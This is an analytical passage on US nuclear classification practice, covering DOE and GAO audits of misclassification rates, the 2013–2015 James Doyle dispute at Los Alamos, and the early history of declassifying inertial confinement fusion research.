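Parts of fusion research stayed secret under guides that were too broad and out of date. Auditors would rarely have noticed, because they normally check documents against the guide. To find a bad guide, they would have to judge for themselves how dangerous it would be to release the information, and be willing to disagree with the headquarters officials who approved the guide. The Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Inspector General Report on Overclassification Misses the Mark* criticizes a Pentagon review for mainly examining how officials classified information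 rather than whether it deserved to be secret. The inspectors did this because they had no generally accepted definition of overclassification.

Estimates of the problem can be far apart. DOE's inspectors found errors in about one document in 600 between 2000 and 2005. *How Many and Where Were the Nukes?* (Burr, 2006) quotes Thomas Blanton, director of the National Security Archive, a private group that publishes declassified records, as saying that even the Bush administration admitted that half of all classified information should not be classified. Blanton was campaigning against secrecy and talking about the whole government. But both figures could be true of the same files if reviewers were accurately applying guides that classified too much information.

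### DOE's inspections, 2000 to 2005

The lower figure comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Managing Sensitive Information* (2006) analysed 34 inspections in which DOE's Office of Classification checked 12,170 documents, or about 226,000 pages. The inspectors judged 20 documents misclassified, a rate of 0.16 per cent, and found no errors at 25 of the 34 sites. Most of the 20 needed to be classified but had the wrong level or category. Several should have been classified and were not, which GAO considered the greater concern.

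The weapons laboratories did worse than average. Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia's two sites together had 10 of the 20 errors but only 1,032 of the documents, a rate of about 1 per cent. The rate for all the other sites combined was about 0.09 per cent. The laboratories may have had harder documents, and at Los Alamos the inspectors asked for the documents that interested them most, which would tend to raise the number of errors found.

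At Los Alamos in May 2005, the inspectors read 314 classified documents and found four at the wrong level or category. They also read 135 new unclassified documents, and one, in the laboratory's technical library, contained classified information on nuclear weapons. At Sandia two months earlier, they had found two such documents among about 170. About 1% of the unclassified documents they read at the two laboratories therefore contained classified information. The Los Alamos team also checked nearly 6,500 pages on or linked from the laboratory's public website, and GAO lists no errors on those pages. Two reviewers have to clear public material, so this is modest evidence that the second review is useful.

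None of these rates is a reliable estimate for DOE as a whole. DOE has no complete inventory of its classified documents and cannot draw a random sample. At Los Alamos, the inspectors could enter any vault or library but agreed not to request documents on how to control and detonate nuclear weapons. At an NNSA office in Albuquerque, local officials chose a set of documents and the inspectors picked from those. The inspection reports mentioned none of these arrangements. GAO recommended that DOE select documents more randomly and fully disclose its selection method, and later recorded that DOE had begun to disclose it.

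Even trained inspectors can disagree about what counts as an error. They originally reported two more misclassified documents, at DOE's Kansas City Plant, but the plant appealed and the Office of Classification agreed that its inspectors had been wrong.

GAO did not check DOE's documents because it could not find the necessary expertise outside DOE, but it did check Pentagon documents for a companion report. According to the Federation of American Scientists, GAO questioned the classification of 29 documents from the office of the Secretary of Defense, or 26 per cent of its sample. DOE probably classifies more accurately than the Pentagon, since it relies much more on detailed guides. But a gap that large must also be partly due to outsiders examining the Pentagon's documents while DOE examined its own.

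### Reviews under the 2010 Act

The Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010 required a review at every agency with an official who can make original classification decisions, according to CIGIE (2019), the council of federal inspectors general. DOE's review was the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of Controls Over the Department's Classification of National Security Information* (2014). The inspectors examined 231 documents and emails from headquarters, the Nevada Field Office and Sandia.

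They found errors in 65 per cent of them, but nearly all were mistakes in the labels, such as a missing declassification date or paragraphs without their own markings. Only five items had the wrong classification:

- One email was marked classified but contained nothing secret.
- Three emails were marked unclassified but had classified attachments.
- One document was marked as National Security Information but contained Formerly Restricted Data, so the government might have declassified it automatically and too early.

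In a review that Congress ordered because it was worried about excessive secrecy, four of the five serious errors therefore erred towards disclosure.

A second review, the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Followup Review of Controls Over the Department's Classification of National Security Information* (2017), covered 232 items and, unlike the first, found none classified too low. Seventeen had what DOE calls major errors, which include overclassification and wrong declassification instructions, but the inspectors did not say how many of the 17 were overclassified. Another 153 had only marking errors. At one site, many of these came from a single template that staff had based on an incorrect example in DOE's marking guide.

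| Audit | Items checked | Covered Restricted Data? | Substantive errors | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO, 2006 | 12,170 | Yes | 20 | Mostly the wrong level or category; several secrets left unclassified |
| Department of Energy Office of Inspector General, 2014 | 231 | No | 5 | One too strict, four too lax |
| Department of Energy Office of Inspector General, 2017 | 232 | No | 17 | None underclassified; number overclassified not given |

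Both reviews under the Act left out Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data, which the inspectors described in 2014 as the vast majority of DOE's classified information. The Information Security Oversight Office, the government's classification watchdog, in 2005 rated DOE's programme among the best, but it too has no authority over nuclear secrets. In all these audits, only DOE's own staff checked decisions about Restricted Data, the category that matters most for weapons physicists' papers. Errors also come to light outside these audits, as with six misclassifications at Los Alamos reported in 2015.

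### The Los Alamos employee without authority

The inquiry into the Los Alamos employee who reviewed five internal documents without authority began in June 2021, after an anonymous complaint to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General alleged that the employee had been impersonating a derivative classifier for over a year. The inquiry was mainly about who was reviewing documents, and only incidentally about whether the decisions were right. The employee's decisions on all five documents were right.

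"Impersonating" was probably too harsh a word for someone misled by an unofficial list. Individual divisions kept such lists because they thought they could maintain them better than the Classification Office. They had some reason to think so, since in October 2020 the list on the old official website was nine months out of date. The office had a newer list that updated instantly, but the links in its handbook for classifiers still led to the old one. The annual security course explained where to find an authorised classifier, but the employee was short of time and had skipped the material to go straight to the test, which did not cover this.

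The inspectors recommended that the laboratory:

1. make sure all employees know where to find the official list, and keep it accurate;
2. abolish the unofficial lists;
3. add test questions on how to find an authorised classifier, and stop people from skipping to the end of the course;
4. periodically check internal documents to confirm that authorised people reviewed them.

NNSA accepted all four and promised to finish them by the end of September 2022. The fourth is the most relevant to error rates. Los Alamos checks a sample of its classification decisions every year, but an internal document could enter the sample only if someone had sent it through RASSTI or stored it in the database of classified publications. The annual check could therefore have missed this employee's work indefinitely.

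### Secrets in other agencies' files

The best evidence on the opposite error, failing to recognise secrets, comes from the National Archives. In the 1990s, agencies other than the Department of Energy (DOE) declassified large quantities of old records, some of which contained nuclear secrets that their reviewers had missed. In 1998 Congress ordered DOE to find these records and report on them. The first report, in August 1999, covered about 948,000 pages. According to DOE, the released documents that contained nuclear secrets came to about 14,890 pages. DOE's reviewers had stopped about 22,500 more pages before release. These totals seem to count whole documents, so most of the pages may have been harmless.

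Later reports counted the classified pages themselves. The figures below come from the Department of Energy (2000), the department's mid-2006 report, Aftergood's *DOE Reports on Inadvertent Disclosures of Classified Info* (2006), and the department's *Twenty-Fifth Report on Inadvertent Releases of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data* (2007).

| Report | Pages examined | Classified pages found | Rate per million pages |
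|---|---|---|---|
| Second, February 2000 | 52 million | About 40 | 0.8 |
| Twenty-first, mid-2006 | 2,591,400 | 9 | 3.5 |
| Twenty-second, August 2006 | 465,000 | 736 | 1,600 |
| Twenty-fifth, May 2007 | 4,031,160 | 1,193 | 300 |

The highest rate is about 2,000 times the lowest, so an average would mean very little. Mistakes cluster in particular sets of files. All 515 documents in the 2007 report came from the State Department and the Army, and 307 had carried wrong or inadequate markings, some since they were written, so a later reviewer with no nuclear training would have had little warning. None came from DOE, which suggests that trained reviewers with detailed guides catch most nuclear secrets.

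These pages may not all have been dangerous. Of the 1,193 pages, 854 contained Formerly Restricted Data, such as where the Army stored its weapons around 1960 and how many it had. The Department of Energy argued that revealing old deployments could harm relations with the host countries, and that early weapon designs are especially useful to someone new to building them because they are simpler. The argument about designs is strong, but it applies only to the design information, which was the smaller part.

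Burr calculates that by August 2006 DOE had spent $22 million and withdrawn 6,640 pages, or about $3,300 a page. He accepts the case for retrieving weapon designs, but not for much of the rest. In the same period, Pentagon and DOE reviewers were deleting Cold War figures for American missiles from old documents, although successive defence secretaries had published them. Pentagon reviewers blacked out charts copied from a defence secretary's public 1971 report, then released them on appeal in September 2006. They had also redacted a 1974 briefing paper by Henry Kissinger, removing figures that the government had released in 1999.

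An outdated guide therefore distorts both error rates, because unnecessary secrecy counts as correct and the release of a harmless old number counts as a leak.

### Do reviewers lean towards secrecy?

Formally, the rules at Los Alamos treat overclassification and underclassification alike. Sinkula tells classifiers that marking a document Secret Restricted Data when it should be Confidential is also misclassification. An honest mistake in either direction rarely leads to a security infraction, so reviewers have no formal reason to overclassify as a precaution.

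DOE's procedures are less balanced. On the error scale that the DOE Office of Inspector General used in 2017, underclassification is "critical" and overclassification only "major". One site that the office visited for its 2014 review had checked only its unclassified documents each year, so it could find underclassified documents but not overclassified ones. DOE later made it add classified documents to the sample. At one NNSA site, the classified email system marked every message Secret Restricted Data, the highest marking it allowed, regardless of content. The inspectors found no email that had been overclassified as a result, but they did not assess whether the system's markings were correct.

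Critics see the same attitude in the search of the archives. In 2006 the Federation of American Scientists described the search as a policy of "absolute risk avoidance" that made no allowance for how old or harmless a secret was. Burr blames unrealistic guidelines and the lack of any disincentive to classify improperly.

The audits provide little evidence that individual reviewers lean towards secrecy. Four of the 314 classified documents at Los Alamos had errors, but none of the four should have been open. The 2014 review found that reviewers were too lax more often than too strict, and the 2017 review found the reverse. Any bias towards secrecy is more likely to be in the guides or in decisions that leave no record. If a physicist drops a paragraph after a classifier privately raises a concern, or decides not to write the paper, inspectors have no wrongly marked document to find.

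### An invented example: 10,000 papers

Suppose a laboratory reviews 10,000 papers a year, about as many public documents as Los Alamos clears, and 200 of them contain something classified. If its reviewers judge 99 per cent of both classified and unclassified papers correctly, they stop 198 of the classified papers and release two. They also wrongly stop 98 of the 9,800 unclassified papers, so about a third of the 296 papers they stop contain nothing classified.

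The table shows how the two errors change under other invented assumptions.

| Assumption | Secrets released per year | Papers wrongly stopped per year |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, wrong 1 per cent of the time | 2 | 98 |
| A more cautious reviewer, who misses 0.5 per cent of secrets but wrongly stops 2 per cent of open papers | 1 | 196 |
| Two independent reviewers, each wrong 1 per cent of the time, either of whom can stop a paper | 0.02 | 195 |
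| One reviewer, wrong 0.16 per cent of the time | 0.3 | 16 |

Wrongly stopped papers outnumber leaks in every row because most papers contain no secrets. In the second row, extra caution prevents one leak a year but wrongly stops 98 more papers. The third row looks much better, with one leak every 50 years, but it exaggerates the benefit of a second review because real reviewers are not independent. They use the same guides, and the second usually knows what the first decided. If a guide omits a topic, both are likely to miss the same secret.

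The last row uses the overall rate from DOE's inspections, which is generous because the samples were not random. Even at that rate, the laboratory would release a secret about every three years and wrongly stop a paper about every three weeks. Many of the stopped papers would still be published after the author removed a sentence, as the metallurgist did, but the laboratory could not recall a released secret.

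## Contesting a decision: the James Doyle case

An author can challenge a reviewer's decision that a paper is classified. In January 2013, Los Alamos cleared an article by James Doyle, a political scientist at the laboratory. Five days after the article appeared online, the laboratory ruled that part of it was secret. Doyle tried nearly every available way to challenge the ruling but did not get it reversed, and in July 2014 he lost his job.

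### Who hears a challenge

Sinkula describes the procedure at Los Alamos as it stood in 2018:

1. The author asks the derivative classifier to explain the decision. They may bring in another classifier or an expert on the subject.
2. If that does not settle the matter, the author appeals to the laboratory's Classification Office.
3. The author can make the challenge formal by putting it in writing and asking for a written reply. If the Classification Office's answer is unsatisfactory, the challenge can go to the Classification Officer at DOE's Los Alamos Field Office.
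4. The field office sends it on to the NNSA's Classification Officer.
5. That officer coordinates the challenge with DOE's Office of Classification.

Authors may also skip these steps and write directly to DOE's Office of Classification. This is most useful when the laboratory's Classification Officer made the disputed decision, since no other reviewer there can overrule it. The laboratory's Classification Office offers to help authors prepare a formal challenge, so an author who accepts may get help from the people who made the decision.

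Sinkula promises that "under no circumstances" will a challenger face retribution, but does not explain what an author could do if the laboratory broke the promise. Doyle sought protection under DOE's whistleblower rules.

### The article and its reviewers

Doyle had worked on nuclear nonproliferation at Los Alamos since 1997. He held a Q clearance, had separate access to intelligence on foreign nuclear programmes, and was a derivative classifier. His article, "Why Eliminate Nuclear Weapons?", attacked the theory of nuclear deterrence, which underlies most of the laboratory's work.

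According to the Center for Public Integrity, a non-profit news organisation that investigated the case, Doyle expected the article to cause a stir. He said that after an article in 2010, a manager told him the laboratory would review such work for "message and political content" as well as for secrets. He showed a draft of the new article to another senior manager, who asked him to balance it with arguments in favour of nuclear weapons. Doyle's supervisor, who was at that meeting, agreed that managers wanted Doyle to rethink his approach, but said nobody there raised a concern about classified information and that they would not have asked the laboratory to stop publication.

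On 29 January 2013 Diana Hollis, an analyst who later headed Los Alamos's Classification Office, cleared the article for unlimited public release. The London journal *Survival* published it online on 1 February. A scientist in the laboratory's weapons directorate then complained to Scott Gibbs, an associate director, that it might contain classified information. Gibbs called the Classification Office, which told him it had already cleared the article. Within hours he heard that a House Armed Services Committee staff member had raised the same concern.

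The timing of the committee's interest later raised suspicion, because laboratory officials and Republican members of the committee were trying to find money for a $6.5 billion plutonium factory at Los Alamos. Mark S. Zaid, P.C.'s *In the matter of James E. Doyle, Case No. WBU-14-0002* (2014), a petition that Doyle's lawyer sent to the Energy Secretary, includes a *Science* article in which a committee spokesperson said that the staff member had asked only about classification and had not objected to Doyle's views. Gibbs had heard the same.

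On 6 February the Classification Officer, Daniel Gerth, ruled that part of the article was classified. At a meeting the next day, Doyle and three other derivative classifiers told him that it was not, according to *In the matter of James E. Doyle* (2014). That decision, by the DOE's internal tribunal, the Office of Hearings and Appeals, relies on Doyle's account of the meeting. Gerth's view became the laboratory's official position. Doyle appealed without success, and DOE's Office of Classification and the State Department agreed with Gerth.

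| Reviewer | Date | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Diana Hollis, classification analyst | 29 January 2013 | Unclassified |
| Daniel Gerth, Classification Officer | 6 February 2013 | Partly classified |
| Four derivative classifiers, including Doyle | 7 February 2013 | Unclassified |
| DOE's Office of Classification | Later | Partly classified |
| State Department | Later | Partly classified |

Most of the laboratory's reviewers agreed with Doyle, but the procedure settles disagreements by rank. When asked about the meeting, Gerth told the Center for Public Integrity, "I'm the only classification officer at the lab." Deciding by rank is reasonable in principle, because a laboratory needs one answer and senior officials may know of guidance that others have not seen. The disagreement still matters, because Doyle had relied on a trained reviewer's decision and other trained reviewers thought that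 decision was right.

### The home computer and the clearances

Once part of the article was classified, so were the drafts that contained the same information. Security staff learned that Doyle had moved some drafts between his office computer and his home computer, and ordered him to bring the home computer in. He refused, but says he gave in when officials told him he would lose a day's pay for every day he held out. A security expert then spent 20 minutes searching the computer, which also held Doyle's bank records and one of his children's college applications, and deleted the drafts. Doyle later found a copy the expert had missed.

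Meanwhile, anyone could read the published version. The editor of *Survival* told the Center for Public Integrity that Los Alamos made no effort to have it withdrawn. Both parts of this response make sense under the secrecy rules, though together they had little effect except on Doyle. Classified text may not stay on a private computer, and a request to the journal would have confirmed that the article contained a secret.

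Los Alamos also cancelled his work travel, put him on unpaid leave for one day and suspended his Q clearance for 30 days. In his complaint to DOE, Doyle said the unpaid day came after he had complained to the laboratory's office for employee concerns. The Center for Public Integrity attributes the suspended clearance and the travel ban to his initial refusal over the computer. According to an internal review, he was "initially combative and uncooperative" but later cooperated fully. Doyle admits he was upset but denies losing his temper. The laboratory can point to his refusal as an ordinary reason for at least some of these measures.

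Later that February, Doyle lost his access to intelligence on foreign programmes, and this loss lasted longer. Gibbs attributed it to a routine review, in which people lose access they do not need for their current projects. Mark Zaid, Doyle's lawyer, pointed out that Doyle could have appealed if the laboratory had revoked his clearance, but it had only stopped sponsoring the clearance, so he had nothing to appeal. Both men could be right, since an employer can use a routine power to punish someone.

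### Two bulletins

In his challenge, Doyle argued that Gerth had applied the wrong classification bulletin. Gerth had relied on one that the tribunal's decision calls WPN-136, but Doyle thought Gerth should have followed GEN-16, which contains the no-comment policy.

DOE has since released the first bulletin's title and date but blacked out most of the rest. The bulletin is dated 6 September 2012 and concerns the release of information "relating to the potential for an Israeli nuclear capability". *Declaration of Edith A. Chalk* (Chalk 2018) gives the correct abbreviation as WNP-136. Chalk, who ran the DOE office that develops classification guides, was defending the deletions in court against IRmep, a group that studies US policy in the Middle East. She testified that the State Department considered some of the text to be National Security Information and that the bulletin was still in effect.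 IRmep's *Challenging the secret "Israel Nuclear Weapons Gag Order" WNP-136*, updated in December 2019 after the court gave its opinion that September, still describes the bulletin as secret, which suggests that the group did not get the full text.

No official has said which words in Doyle's article were classified. The Center for Public Integrity concluded that the problem was most likely a passing reference to Israel's nuclear weapons. Israel neither confirms nor denies having them, and US officials also avoid confirming it. IRmep points to a sentence that begins, "Nuclear weapons did not deter Egypt and Syria from attacking Israel in 1973". Outside experts who spoke to *Science* suspected either the mention of Israel or a passage about documents on a Cold War misunderstanding that might have led to nuclear war.

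The bulletin's title and the State Department's involvement both make Israel the much more likely answer. The State Department has no authority over atomic energy secrets, but it can classify information that affects foreign relations. Gibbs told the Center for Public Integrity that the government had a "long-standing disagreement" over whether the material was classified at all.

If the inference is right, the article contained nothing that would help anyone build a weapon, and the government was trying to avoid confirming a fact that newspapers routinely print. Avoiding confirmation can have diplomatic value, because an official statement might force Washington or its allies to respond. But that value depends on who is speaking, and Doyle was a contractor's employee writing under his own name, with a note that his views were not the laboratory's.

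The two bulletins may be compatible, since WNP-136 apparently helps a classifier decide whether a statement is secret and GEN-16 applies to secrets that are already public. GEN-16 was a weak defence of the article, because it does not let cleared authors repeat such secrets, but it was a better argument against the laboratory's reaction. Doyle asked DOE to rule that the article was classified in error and to handle it under the no-comment policy, as he said Los Alamos had handled another document.

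*Doyle Whistleblower Case* (Doyle, 2015), a letter to Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz, gives an example of unequal treatment. Doyle wrote that in April 2013 Gerth cleared an article for a laboratory magazine that contained the same information as Doyle's. Its author had a security clearance and sat on the board of the company that ran Los Alamos. Nobody seems to have confirmed or refuted this in public. If true, it would be hard to reconcile with even-handed use of WNP-136, though confusion over a new bulletin could also explain it.

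Los Alamos and DOE avoided naming Doyle's article, in keeping with the no-comment policy. The tribunal referred only to an article in "an international journal", but it also gave Doyle's name and the month, and only one of his published articles matched. Zaid's petition links to that article without confirming or denying that it is the right one. According to a *Los Angeles Times* column attached to the petition, Doyle and Zaid could not discuss the article even with each other.

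### Writing in private time

Doyle wrote the article over several months in his spare time. The laboratory's rules did not require him to submit it, but he did so "in the spirit of following best practice", according to an internal review. David Clark, the head of a Los Alamos education centre, completed that review for the research integrity office in September 2013.

Los Alamos traditionally reviewed official and private work differently. *Science* reports that an article that did not claim to represent the laboratory generally needed approval from only one classifier. For official publications, managers could also consider whether the content fitted the laboratory's policy positions. Doyle told the magazine that he had reason to expect difficulty with the official route.

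Clark examined whether Los Alamos had used classification to suppress Doyle's opinions. He concluded that Doyle had followed the rules, that both Doyle and the officials who thought the article classified had acted in good faith, and that there was no evidence of a violation of intellectual freedom. The Center for Public Integrity, which obtained the five-page review, notes that Clark did not explain how he reached the last conclusion. Clark also worked for the laboratory he was judging, and he finished the review ten months before it dismissed Doyle.

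He was more critical of the system, calling the classification rules "vague and confusing" and asking how many classifiers' opinions an employee had to collect "before he/she believes the result". He also found that the laboratory had cleared another article that DOE later declared classified. He considered this situation unacceptable for employees.

Clark recommended that employees submit anything they write as private citizens for classification review if it relates to their work. Andrew Weston-Dawkes, director of DOE's Office of Classification, took a similar view when he rejected Doyle's appeal. The Center for Public Integrity quotes him as warning that when a publication identifies its author as a laboratory employee, "it is inferred to express the knowledge gained as a cleared Government employee". *Science* attributes much the same remark to Gerth.

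This is the reasoning behind the no-comment policy. It is sound as a point about secrecy, because readers may still assume that a cleared author knows the facts, even with a disclaimer. The review rule in Sinkula's 2018 handbook also makes no exception for private work.

The risk is that managers will also use the review to control opinions. Clark's recommendation covered only classification, but papers that go through the laboratory's electronic release system also need a line manager's approval. A physicist who writes a criticism of weapons policy at home might then need permission from a manager whose budget depends on that policy. A stricter rule would have made no difference for Doyle, since he had asked for a review and passed it.

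### Why the whistleblower complaint failed

On 6 November 2013 Doyle filed a complaint under Part 708 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, DOE's programme to protect contractors' employees from retaliation. The programme dates from 1992. As it stood in 2014, it covered employees who told their employer or a responsible official about something they reasonably believed to be one of the following:

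- a substantial violation of a law, rule or regulation;
- a substantial and specific danger to workers or to public health or safety;
- fraud, gross mismanagement, gross waste of funds or abuse of authority.

DOE can dismiss a complaint before investigating it. *In the Matter of Cara Zosh* (DOE Office of Hearings and Appeals, 2026) concerns another Los Alamos employee, who appealed after the local field office dismissed a complaint for lack of jurisdiction. If DOE does not dismiss the complaint, an investigator examines the facts, an administrative judge holds a hearing, and either side can appeal to the director of the tribunal. The remedies include reinstatement and back pay, according to the DOE Office of Hearings and Appeals (2026) in another recent Los Alamos case.

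In his complaint, Doyle asked DOE to rule that Gerth had classified the article in error, restore his access to foreign intelligence, reimburse his lost pay and legal fees, and guarantee that the laboratory would not retaliate again. The NNSA dismissed the complaint on 23 January 2014 without an investigation, and Doyle appealed.

The NNSA's first reason was that the programme excludes people who improperly disclose classified information while making a protected disclosure. The DOE Office of Hearings and Appeals rejected this on 24 June 2014. The exclusion did not apply because Doyle had published the information in a journal rather than revealing it while reporting wrongdoing to an official.

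But the tribunal accepted the second reason, that the complaint lacked merit on its face. Its director, Poli Marmolejos, found that Doyle was essentially disagreeing with a classification decision, and that a "debatable assertion" that an official had misapplied guidance did not disclose a substantial violation of the law. He also found that Gerth had not abused his authority, because making such decisions was Gerth's job and both DOE and the State Department had upheld this one.

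The distinction between a wrong decision and an unlawful one is sensible. If every disputed classification counted as a possible violation of the law, every author who lost a challenge could become a whistleblower, and the tribunal would have to judge what should be secret, a subject in which it has no particular expertise.

However, the distinction leaves a gap, because the programme protects people who report serious wrongdoing, while a scientist who challenges a classification decision usually claims only that an official has made a mistake. A laboratory that punishes the scientist for saying so breaks the promise that Sinkula describes, but Part 708 may not cover the punishment. Honest challenges are most useful on topics where experts disagree, but the protection is weakest there because those topics are by definition debatable. Clark's finding that everyone had acted in good faith cleared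 Doyle of misconduct but made it harder for him to accuse Gerth of breaking the law.

In August 2014 Zaid asked Moniz to overturn the decision, arguing that Gerth had violated Executive Order 13526, which forbids officials to classify information to prevent embarrassment. According to Mark S. Zaid, P.C., the tribunal had assumed an honest difference of opinion and never let Doyle gather evidence about Gerth's motives. This is a serious objection because an employee can rarely prove an official's motive before an investigation begins.

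Zaid also relied on a section of the order that restricts reclassifying information after its release and requires the agency head to approve it in writing. That argument was weaker because the restriction applies to information that the government has declassified. Hollis had only judged that the article contained no secrets, and if she was wrong, the information had been classified all along.

DOE declined to review the case, according to a letter to Moniz from several organisations, published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

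### Layoff or retaliation

By then Doyle no longer worked at Los Alamos. On 8 July 2014, two weeks after the tribunal rejected his appeal, the laboratory told him it was laying him off. The day before, the Center for Public Integrity had asked the NNSA about his article. Arranging a layoff normally takes more than a day, so the question probably did not cause this one.

The laboratory said that it had no funding for Doyle's area of expertise, that it had made several small layoffs in the previous 18 months, and that his writing had nothing to do with the decision. His division leader repeated this in an email to staff and encouraged them to keep publishing. Doyle's former supervisor, who respected his work, also told the Center for Public Integrity that funding for his speciality had been hard to find for years.

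Zaid replied that Doyle was the only person in his group of 50 to lose his job, and put the odds of that at 2 per cent. This is a poor argument, because one person in 50 is always 2 per cent of the group, and managers do not choose people for layoffs at random. It would be more useful to know whether others with equally little funding kept their jobs. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Los Alamos National Laboratory Files Motion to Dismiss James Doyle Whistleblower Case* (2015), a statement by a group that Doyle joined after his dismissal, points out that Los Alamos laid off only 14 people in 2014, out of more than 10,000. This is a stronger argument, because with so few people laid off, it is more surprising that one of them had an active complaint against the laboratory.

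Several outside experts, including former officials of the Clinton and Obama administrations and the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel, thought the laboratory had punished Doyle for his opinions. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, told *Science* that the laboratory had overreacted and that firing someone for a classification mistake was not typical. Many of these experts supported arms control and sympathised with the article. Gerth also had a different question to answer than they did, which was whether the article matched a bulletin that the public could not read. Steve Fetter, for example, a nuclear physicist who had worked in the Obama White House, saw nothing even sensitive in the article, but he was not answering that question.

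The two explanations may also overlap. The travel ban and the loss of access to intelligence could have made it harder for Doyle to find funded work, in which case the shortage of money was real but partly a result of the earlier dispute.

### The Inspector General's report

In February 2015 the DOE Office of Inspector General published *Allegations Concerning Information Protection at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (DOE/IG-0935), whose findings about the Classification Office help explain how two groups of trained reviewers had disagreed. The report does not name Doyle, Gerth or the bulletin, but one of its cases closely matches Doyle's. Jacobson (2015) made the connection from a leaked draft in *Draft DOE IG Report Raises Problems With LANL Classification Officer*, and sources told the Center for Public Integrity that the inspectors had looked into the Doyle case.

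The inspectors found six misclassified documents. They traced four of the errors to a single bulletin, which the Classification Officer had not distributed promptly or explained to reviewers. In the case that resembles Doyle's, an analyst cleared an employee's article without the necessary guidance. After publication, another employee objected. A second analyst also judged the article unclassified, but the Classification Officer then ruled it classified. In another case, a manager who had not received the latest bulletin approved a presentation, and an employee unknowingly disclosed classified information at a large public event.

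The Classification Officer told the inspectors that he had put the bulletin on a shared drive, notified staff the next day and asked an analyst to send it to the laboratory's derivative classifiers. The analysts said he had neither notified staff nor asked an analyst to send it. He could not produce the written delegation that DOE's rules required. He did not issue guidance on how to interpret the bulletin until almost two years after it came out, when the inspection had already begun, and he did not distribute that guidance properly.

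If the article was Doyle's and the bulletin was WNP-136, Hollis reviewed the article almost five months after DOE issued the bulletin but lacked the guidance she needed to apply it. Gerth then overruled a mistake he had helped to cause. This supports Clark's view that the reviewers disagreed in good faith. It also makes the treatment of Doyle look harsher, because he had gone to the right office and received a wrong answer through no fault of his own.

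One analyst believed that the new bulletin conflicted with existing guidance. Another said that the Classification Officer had never explained why one article was classified when others on the same subject were not. Doyle cited this to support his claim of unequal treatment.

The other two misclassifications were the Classification Officer's own:

- He wrote a classified paper on an unclassified computer system and emailed it, encrypted, to someone at Sandia. He assured officials that he had used a classified system, but the laboratory's security team found that he had tried to delete the material from the unclassified one.
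- He judged a research proposal to be unclassified, and another agency later found that it was classified. The original stayed in the laboratory's unclassified library for another six months.

He did not report either incident to the security team, although the rules required it. Doyle lost pay and his clearance over an article that the laboratory had approved. This is hard to reconcile with senior managers' response to complaints about the Classification Officer. They told the inspectors that they had total confidence in him and blamed the complaints on disgruntled employees. The federal manager who oversaw the programme said that he knew of no problems, although an evaluation by DOE headquarters had identified similar ones and he had received the data.

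Gerth, who had retired in May 2014, told the Center for Public Integrity that the report was "technically inaccurate" but did not elaborate. Doyle was also disappointed. He had told the inspectors that his article had been overclassified, but they examined only the management of the office. They accepted that the article was classified and did not consider whether it should have been.

The NNSA accepted the inspectors' three recommendations, which were to improve federal oversight, distribute and explain guidance on time, and look for other errors with the same cause.

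### The inquiry into the dismissal

In September 2014 Frank Klotz, the head of the NNSA, asked the Inspector General to find out whether Doyle had lost his job partly or wholly because of the article, but the Inspector General's report did not address the dismissal. Klotz also promised to review the classification guidance for ambiguity, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Energy Dept to Review Classification Standards for Clarity* (2014). The federation's president had urged this, arguing that two reviewers should never be able to reach opposite conclusions about the same manuscript. That is too much to ask when reviewers must judge what a reader could infer, but it is more reasonable when the question is whether an author may write that Israel has nuclear weapons.

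Doyle had filed a second complaint under Part 708, this time about his dismissal. Zaid argued that the laboratory had retaliated against him for pursuing his earlier challenge, so the case no longer depended only on whether Gerth had broken the law. The NNSA accepted the complaint on 5 November 2014. Mediation began in Washington on 14 January 2015, and the first meeting ended without an agreement (Jacobson, 2015, *NNSA Accepts Second Whistleblower Claim From Laid-Off Los Alamos Analyst*). Doyle did not want to return to what he called a "toxic" atmosphere, and he wanted 18 to 24 months' severance pay. Los Alamos had offered three and a half months.

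On 25 August 2015 the laboratory's contractor asked the tribunal to dismiss the second complaint. Doyle wrote to Moniz six days later to object that the promised inquiry had never taken place, even though Klotz had repeated the promise to Senator Edward Markey in February. Nuclear Watch New Mexico agreed that the inquiry had not happened and said it should come before any ruling.

There seems to be no public record of a ruling on the motion, a settlement, or an Inspector General's report on the dismissal. Mediation is confidential, so the two sides may have settled without announcing it. The results of Klotz's review of the guidance do not appear to be public either, and DOE was still using WNP-136 in July 2018.

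## How fusion research was declassified

A change to a classification guide can free a whole field of research, as happened with inertial confinement fusion, whereas a successful challenge of the kind James Doyle attempted frees only one paper. In this type of fusion, a powerful laser or particle beam, called a driver, compresses and heats a tiny capsule of hydrogen isotopes until they fuse and release energy. Physicists hope it will eventually generate electricity. By 1990 seven American laboratories and about 1,250 scientists and engineers were working on it, and the government had spent $2.5 billion, according to the National Research Council's *Second Review of the Department of Energy's Inertial Confinement Fusion Program* (1990). Much of what these researchers knew about the capsules stayed secret until December 1993.

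### The overlap with weapons

The government ran the research as part of its nuclear weapons programme, because heating, imploding and burning a capsule involves the same basic physics as a nuclear weapon. Weapons scientists also used the fusion lasers. In the 1989 fiscal year, a fifth of the experiments on Nova, Livermore's largest laser, concerned weapons physics. But the National Research Council concluded that fusion experiments alone could not provide an adequate basis for designing a new weapon, partly because they are much smaller than a weapon and involve no fission. A fusion paper could therefore be relevant to weapons without explaining how to build one.

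Secrecy lasted longest for indirect drive, a method in which beams heat a small cavity around the fuel capsule and the resulting x-rays compress the fuel. This is closer to the way a hydrogen bomb works than direct drive, in which the beams strike the capsule itself.

### Heating was open, compression was secret

Ray Kidder, who later testified for *The Progressive*, led Livermore's laser fusion work from 1962. In 1964, according to DOE's list of declassifications, which the Federation of American Scientists has posted, the Atomic Energy Commission declassified research on lasers below a certain power but kept secret any use of a laser that ignited fusion fuel. By July 1970, under the commission's *Lasers and Thermonuclear Burn* (1970), a physicist might be free to discuss heating a uniform lump of fuel, but work aimed at a pure fusion explosion was Secret Restricted Data.

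Kidder (2006) recalls in *Laser Fusion* that his Livermore group had been calculating since 1964 how lasers might compress fuel, but could publish only on heating it. In 1968, for example, he published a paper on heating a bare ball of deuterium gas. Compression greatly reduces the laser energy needed for ignition, so foreign colleagues must have found it "very odd" that Livermore seemed to ignore it.

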